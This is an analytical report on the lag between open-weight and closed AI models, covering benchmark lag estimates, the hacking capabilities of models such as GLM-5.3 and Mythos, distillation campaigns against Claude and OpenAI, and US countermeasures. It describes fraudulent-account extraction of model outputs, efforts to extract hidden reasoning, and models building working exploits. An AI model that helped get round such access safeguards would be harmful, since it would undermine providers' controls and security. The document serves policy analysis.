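Pretraining loss does not measure the gains from post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the resulting models cost more to run.

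The gains vary by task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began using much more reinforcement learning. The exception was a coding test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers had not focused on.

The Chinese developer Z.ai showed how much post-training can improve a model without new pretraining. It built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released in June 2026, and said it had only scaled up post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the new model beat Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which is about three times its size, on many benchmarks, and beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some, but that it is probably narrower than those closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it trailed the leading closed models by six to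 seven months on cybersecurity.

It is unclear how much this cost. Z.ai said it used more compute, more varied tasks and more "environments", the simulated settings in which a model is trained. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. Developers may be able to buy some of what they need. Interconnects has heard from many sources that American data companies are selling products to Chinese laboratories, possibly including the same environments that leading US developers use, though it is unsure how large this market is.

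Post-training shortens the wait most when the base model's weights are already public, because a group can then skip the cost of pretraining. In the earlier illustration, a group with $5 million needed the cost of a $500 million capability to fall a hundredfold. If $450 million of that was for pretraining and somebody else had published a suitable base model, the group would need only a tenfold fall in the remaining $50 million, which would take half as long at any constant percentage rate of decline. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model use it, so the group would still have to supply any specialised knowledge the base model lacked.

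## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models is often the best guide to how long a restriction will last, since most people get a capability through published weights. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about three to ten months. Researchers disagree more about what to test and what date to measure the lag from than about which models are better.

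Epoch AI has estimated the lag in general ability and in hacking. AISI and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test individual models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open-weight models took to catch the leading closed model in successive periods.

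| Estimate | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Broad index, 2023–2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, 15 benchmarks | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
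| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Coding, research and office tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

### How to calculate a lag

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method that Ho and colleagues developed for putting models and tests on one scale. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with about 153.5. GPT-5 (150.0), GPT-5 Pro (150.2) and GPT-5.1 (149.7) score slightly lower than Kimi K2.6. Its lag is therefore 153 days, or five months.

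Small errors in the scores can change this figure a lot. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so if it had scored two points higher, the lag would have been more than eight months. Two points is well within the uncertainty, since the index's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3.

To allow for this, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, and measures the lag from the release of a clearly better closed model. Suppose Kimi K2.6 counts as level with everything up to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December. The lag then runs from February 5, 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out, and is about two and a half months, half the earlier figure.

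Epoch AI's four-month estimate is the average of this calculation for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. If an open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one, the average is six months. Six months is probably the better estimate of when open-weight models catch up, because a model that wins in only 6% of resamples is most likely still behind. Someone planning defences might use four months to be safe.

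The October 2025 estimate averaged the lag across all the scores that both kinds of model had reached since January 2023. The lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B for a time matched the best closed model. The rise from 3.5 months to four is poor evidence that the lag grew, because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the first figure and the method changed between the two estimates. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag was a year or less for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip.

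### Lags in hacking

A general index may be a poor guide to any one dangerous capability, and hacking is the one that evaluators have measured most closely. AISI's 70 hacking tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest are suited to a data analyst with little security training, and the hardest require ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older than it, at all four levels of difficulty, though the hardest level had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

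AISI also tests models in simulated company networks, where they must carry out a whole attack without help. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

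AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A longer lag on long attacks is still plausible. If it exists, a skilled person who directs the model one step at a time could use GLM-5.2 much as they would have used Opus 4.6, but someone who wants the model to carry out the whole attack would have to wait longer.

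CAISI used different tests and also found a four-month lag for hacking skills. Its statistical model is a simpler version of Epoch AI's, with a difficulty for each task but no slope. On CAISI's charts, a gain of 400 points in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance to 91%. CAISI fitted one scale to all subjects and another to hacking. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on the all-subject scale and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the hacking scale.

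CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. For the strongest closed models, it used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so the scores mostly reflect what the models can do rather than what their developers let customers do. CAISI published the results on July 17, a month after GLM-5.2 came out, when its weights had already been available for weeks.

A third measurement falls between these two. A study using hacking tasks timed against human professionals reportedly put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the best closed models. This figure comes from 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, which summarises a newsletter's account of the research.

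### The missing measurement in biology

Neither AISI's analysis nor CAISI's gives a lag for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than US models did. But CAISI recorded only whether the model answered and how fully, not whether it was right, so the results describe the model's safeguards.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. The scores are close, but the test mixes biology with physics and chemistry, nearly every strong model now does well on it, and choosing the right answer from a list is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work.

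The hacking figures can't make up for the missing data either, as AISI itself warns. Lags vary by field, partly because developers prioritize different capabilities. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled, and Interconnects notes that Z.ai's flagship models have not handled images at all. For the pathogen risk that Toner thought was already close, the length of the window is largely a guess.

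### Public and private tests

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, unpublished) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
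| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test can't distinguish open-weight models from closed ones because both get nearly everything right. Their similar scores therefore don't show that the lag has vanished.

CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured it as significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The table also shows wide gaps on CTF Archive and ExploitBench, which are both public, so secrecy can't explain every wide gap. Those two benchmarks are also hard, which leaves better models room to score higher.

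A 2026 forum post checked for the same pattern on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model reaching a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models lagged by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

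The most likely reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. They can do this without cheating, by building practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. Interconnects says it is common across the industry to buy data for the benchmarks where a model is behind. It suspects that Z.ai cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because those scores affect its share price. Epoch AI says its own four-month estimate may be too short, partly because of the same weakness on private tests.

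The private tests may overstate the lag, however. People who run them often use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, to keep the questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of one, which could have raised closed models' scores. But the tests may also understate the lag on real work, because even private benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. Much real work is messier, and closed developers with many business customers have more chances to learn from it.

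Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3, a later Moonshot AI model, may score higher on the tests they chose.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's figures suggest that the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag in hacking was six to ten months, compared with four to seven months for the 2026 models.

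Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks. They find that in each new period, open-weight models caught up with the closed model that began it in about half the time this took in the previous period. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, began the second period, and DeepSeek matched it after 8.5 months. Opus 4.5 began the third, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

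This trend has only three points, and they depend on judgement. Cloutier and colleagues start the third period with Opus 4.5 because experts consider it the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 came out two and a half weeks later and did better on the tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and a fall from 8.5 months to six would be much less striking. The 8.5-month figure is also open to dispute. On Epoch AI's index, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months, which would leave no improvement between the second period and the third.

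The forum post found the opposite trend. Its lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since on both public and private tests. These results are compatible with a lag that grows when a closed developer finds a new way to improve its models and shrinks as others work out how it was done. In that case, an estimate made just after a jump will differ from one made just before the next, and neither supports projecting that the lag will fall to zero.

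### Closed models that nobody outside has used

Researchers date closed models by their release, but developers have them earlier. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean Fable 5 reached the public 114 days later. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, and Chinese developers use those months to keep improving their scores.

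The usual lag leaves out the time a developer has a model before releasing it, although that time is part of the exclusivity window. For GPT-4, adding those 218 days to the 14 months DeepSeek-V2 took to catch up gives about 21 months. Defenders gain from the extra months only if the developer warns them or gives them access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Long delays before release are not new, so they do not easily explain a shrinking lag between closed and open-weight models. If the dates for Mythos are right, its delay was about half as long as GPT-4's.

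The other reason Epoch AI gives for why its estimate may be too short is that some models are never released to the public, and an index can include a model only if enough benchmark scores are available. Leaving these models out doesn't affect what an attacker without access to them can do today, but it means the published lag may understate the gap between what leading laboratories have and what everyone else has.

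### Capabilities that nobody has matched yet

The threshold method in the forum post averages only completed catch-ups, so it can understate the lag by leaving out those still in progress. Suppose open-weight models matched three capabilities after four, five and six months, and have gone eight months without matching a fourth. The average for the first three is five months. Including the fourth raises the average to at least 5.75 months, since open-weight models have still not matched it.

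Epoch AI's daily calculation avoids part of the problem, because the lag grows each day that open-weight models don't improve. But it still measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open-weight models, while defenders most want to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months uses closed models from before these jumps, and AISI cautions that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will make similar jumps. Two months after Mythos Preview appeared, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

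Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If open-weight models trailed it by the usual four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview roughly between August and November 2026. If they instead continued on their own previous trend, they would need another seven months and would match it roughly between March and June 2027.

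The first serious open-weight competitor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came in August. Z.ai's model card reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. For the two models that both Z.ai and CAISI tested, Z.ai's scores were two or three points higher than CAISI's. Even allowing for that difference, GLM-5.3 had probably passed GPT-5.5 about four months after GPT-5.5's release, and had come close to Mythos Preview. On this one test, the lead that closed models gained in April did not last much longer than earlier leads. GLM-5.3 does less well on broader measurements.

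### GLM-5.3 and its delayed weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, the most widely reported figure was its 84.5% score on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities in software. The model card lists 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 with its fallback, which passes some requests to a weaker model. Some press reports attributed that score to Mythos 5 instead.

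Either way, the lead of 0.7 points is smaller than the sampling error on a single score, which is about 0.9 points. It amounts to about ten of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. Z.ai also ran the test itself, and only once. Four of the eight models it lists scored between 83 and 85%, which suggests that the benchmark no longer separates the best models from one another.

The same card shows much larger differences on tests of what an attacker would do after finding a flaw. Anthropic's model scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. On ExploitGym, with six hours for each task, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks, Anthropic's model 247 and OpenAI's 293. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai acknowledged its model is better at finding and verifying vulnerabilities than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

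On Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines many tests, GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months, which puts it level with the closed frontier of January or February 2026, before the April jump. GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model on the index in mid-October, so by this measure Mythos Preview's lead had lasted at least six months. This result is hard to reconcile with those of AISI and CAISI, which had already put the weaker GLM-5.2 level with a model from February. The mix of tests can apparently change the result by a model generation, and a six-month lag reported by one evaluator may not describe the same ability as a six-month lag reported by another.

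Accounts differ on whether Z.ai set out to build a hacking model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and the model card describes the hacking ability as emerging faster than expected as post-training grew. If the second account is more accurate, other developers could produce similar models while trying only to make them better at coding, and might not discover the hacking ability until they tested for it.

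Z.ai did test it, and changed its release plans as a result. In a launch post that Interconnects quotes, the company said selected security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 first, in controlled settings. It would then widen access through its interface, and finally release the full weights once safety evaluations were complete. It also described monitoring requests and the model's reasoning on its own platform. Z.ai planned to delay the weights by two weeks, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that it released them after that period of evaluation.

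The two-week delay adds little to a lag of six or seven months. It gave the chosen partners a head start in looking for flaws and Z.ai a chance to strengthen the model's refusals. Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month. Interconnects doubts that holding back one model would achieve much, since another developer could soon publish a similar one.

The distance to the frontier is also weak evidence of whether an open-weight model has passed the level of ability that worries people, which is what matters when the aim is to restrict a fixed capability. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

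## Evidence on distillation from closed models

Open-weight developers may stay within months of the frontier partly through distillation, which means training their own models on closed models' answers. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. The evidence that these developers did it is much stronger than the evidence about how many months it saved them.

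### How a student learns from a teacher

Knowledge distillation, as researchers described it in 2015, trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible output. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because its interface doesn't reveal enough of those probabilities, so they train on its written answers instead. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data", meaning model-generated text, would be a better name for training on these answers.

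The developer sends the teacher model a large set of questions and tasks and saves the answers. It discards the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model to predict the rest, one token (a short fragment of text) at a time. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

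Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can also learn how to work through a problem. Developers of closed models usually hide the full reasoning, and Lambert thinks Google probably began doing so for fear of distillation. A teacher can also mark the student's work or write tasks for it to practise on.

Some abilities transfer to a student model much better than others. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. The sizes in the table are the number of weights a model uses for each token, though R1 has 671 billion weights in total.

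| Model | Size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion weights nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores 22 points lower on GPQA, which requires much more scientific knowledge. The smallest student scores only a little above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. So a small model can learn how to set out and solve a familiar kind of problem, but it can store less of the teacher's other knowledge. The scores also include whatever each student could do before distillation, so they don't measure exactly how much it learned from R1.

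A student model is trained only on the teacher's answers to the questions its developer asked, and it may do badly on anything else. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. Training on more answers doesn't always help. According to Interconnects, researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and finding out which outputs help takes further research.

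A developer that distills from a closed model still has to pay for a lot of computing. Somebody has to pretrain the student first, and the best models then need a lot of reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning is used to generate attempts at tasks, and the student has to generate these itself, even if the developer can buy examples of good solutions from the teacher.

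The student may eventually beat the teacher at some tasks, because a developer can continue training it after distillation. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models made by unauthorised distillation do not replicate the original's full performance, and in September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Lebovic replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that the memorandum's claim no longer consistently holds, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

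### The disclosures and accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1%. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

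Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes only around 4 billion. DeepSeek's collection might be enough to teach a weak model a narrow skill, but it probably wouldn't much improve a model already as strong as DeepSeek's.

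By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. Anthropic said it had detected campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and the figures cover only Claude.

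All of these campaigns used models that Anthropic sold to the public. The company saw no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users can reach. It could have missed some, but the finding makes sense because distillation requires querying the model. Distillation therefore mostly shortens the part of the exclusivity window that comes after public release. A model is much less exposed to it while the developer keeps the model private or shares it with a few partners.

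In an April memorandum to federal agencies, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 US models, including Fable 5.

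Release dates limit how much some of these teacher models can have contributed. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models that the agencies linked to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three came out, so those three could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3's training cost misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. For the original V3, that data must have come from older models, such as some of the GPT-4 variants on the same list. Fable 5 became public in June 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was out by mid-August, so Moonshot had two months at most to use Fable 5's answers, probably late in post-training.

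On September 30 OpenAI described a campaign, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning (OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*). OpenAI reportedly recorded 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts (Downing (2026), *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). It linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence for this. Anthropic gave more detail about how it identified the laboratories, citing network addresses, payment patterns and, in some cases, account data that matched particular staff. But outsiders can't inspect either company's logs. Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips.

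Chinese sources provide some independent support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported in November that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, scoring and refining that material, and training smaller Qwen models on it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on the plans.

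These documents are good evidence that Chinese developers openly and routinely train on American models' answers. But the published projects mostly concern small or specialised models, so they provide little evidence of how much Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 gained from distilling Claude. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't call for distilling American models. US agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they inferred this and presented no direct evidence.

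### The Chinese position

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

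Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says frontier laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The US objects to unauthorised copying. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, within a company or under a permissive licence, from "adversarial" distillation, which often involves covert access and a breach of the provider's terms. Breaching a company's terms does not necessarily break the law, and Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Critics of Anthropic also pointed to its own data collection. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books to train its models.

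US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation but said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, and that it made no concrete commitments.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

The same official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called it "part of the reason", according to Just Security. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) attributed a large portion of the catch-up to distillation but expected it to matter less as reinforcement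 learning grew. But less than a week later, responding to Anthropic's disclosure, he wrote that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training.

Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation makes a developer's use of compute several times more efficient, but probably not the roughly ten times that a developer in the position of MiniMax or Z.ai would need to keep up with Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined.

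The estimate rests on a few cases that are hard to compare. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA but by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, so the savings depend heavily on the skill. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though improvements other than distillation contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. GPT-5-mini does worse on some benchmarks, however, and small models are often worse at recalling facts.

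The formula used earlier for a group waiting for costs to fall can also convert a saving in compute into time. If distillation cuts the compute a developer needs to a third, it saves about ten months of waiting when costs would otherwise fall 3.8-fold a year, and about five months when they would fall 15-fold a year, as Epoch AI's faster estimate of algorithmic progress implies. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on most recent measurements, so even five months would be a large contribution to keeping them close. The conversion is rough because it assumes that compute is what holds the developer back, and because the faster rate may already include gains from distillation. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect as a time gap.

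The number of exchanges is a poor predictor of results. Anthropic counted over six times as many exchanges from Alibaba as from Moonshot between May and July, but Moonshot and Z.ai made the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier that summer. This suggests that a laboratory's own work determines how much it gains from a teacher model's answers. The number of exchanges could still have a large effect, since Alibaba has recently favoured closed models and may not yet have released what it trained.

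Factors other than distillation could also explain the catch-up. Developers can reconstruct a method from public hints once a rival has proved that it works, as several did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Chinese laboratories also build on one another's published work, which Lambert sees as a considerable advantage. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other companies close the remaining gap through post-training.

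These causes are difficult to separate because they reinforce one another. If one laboratory distils Claude and publishes the resulting weights, other laboratories can build on its model without sending any requests to Anthropic. An American official might trace all of their progress back to distillation, while an engineer at one of them would remember mostly engineering work, and both accounts could be correct.

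### Countermeasures

Developers of closed models try to detect distillation by looking for large volumes of repetitive requests from accounts that seem to act together. They also verify customers more strictly, share information about suspicious accounts and hide more of their models' reasoning. The US agencies also recommended giving suspected accounts lower-quality answers without telling them. SecureWorld points out that a company running a large but honest workload can look much like a distiller, and would not know if its answers had got worse.

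Developers probably can't completely prevent distillation while selling access to their models. Lambert thinks they could protect their best models by offering them only inside their own products, but doubts that any leading laboratory will give up its API. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another, and brokers who resell access make replacement accounts easier to get. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US government's plans will frighten Chinese laboratories.

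A developer that can no longer copy one model can also switch to another. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A source familiar with the company said the latest releases from Google and Meta were attractive substitutes. Safeguards at two companies may therefore delay a rival only until a third company releases a model that is nearly as good to distil from.

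### The delays reported in November 2026

Countermeasures seemed to be slowing Chinese developers by late 2026. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but two people told Reuters that it was behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work as well.

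A second restriction came at almost the same time. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, which let them use the chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires an export licence to supply such chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Z.ai's source thought this could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing overseas computing entirely would lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4's release around mid-2027.

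The rule is better suited to keeping developers from training frontier models than to keeping a fixed level of capability out of reach. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s could do that in about five months, so a data centre that stays under the limit could still train a model as capable as those of early 2025. A flagship like GLM-5.5, with about three trillion weights, is much harder to train on so few chips.

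These delays are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether restrictions slow the spread of capabilities, because developers reported slower progress after the restrictions tightened. The timing helps a little in separating the effect of the chip rule from that of the safeguards. GLM-5.5 was already late when the chip rule took effect, so the rule probably explains little of that first delay. The safeguards may not explain much of it either, because Z.ai's existing models have about 750 billion weights, and a developer attempting one four times as large might well miss its target even without restrictions.

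From November 19, the two restrictions overlap. Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule because it trains its models on rented computers abroad, while Z.ai has begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips. If GLM-5.5 appears early in 2027 and Kimi K4 is delayed until the middle of the year, that would be some evidence that access to chips was the tighter constraint, although the two companies differ in many other ways.

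The sourcing is also a weakness, because Reuters relied on anonymous sources and only one of them linked GLM-5.5's delay to distillation safeguards. Someone close to a delayed project may prefer to blame a foreign rival rather than the company's own engineers. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters. The forecast that Moonshot's interval will double assumes that the company loses all its overseas computing, but it is already looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

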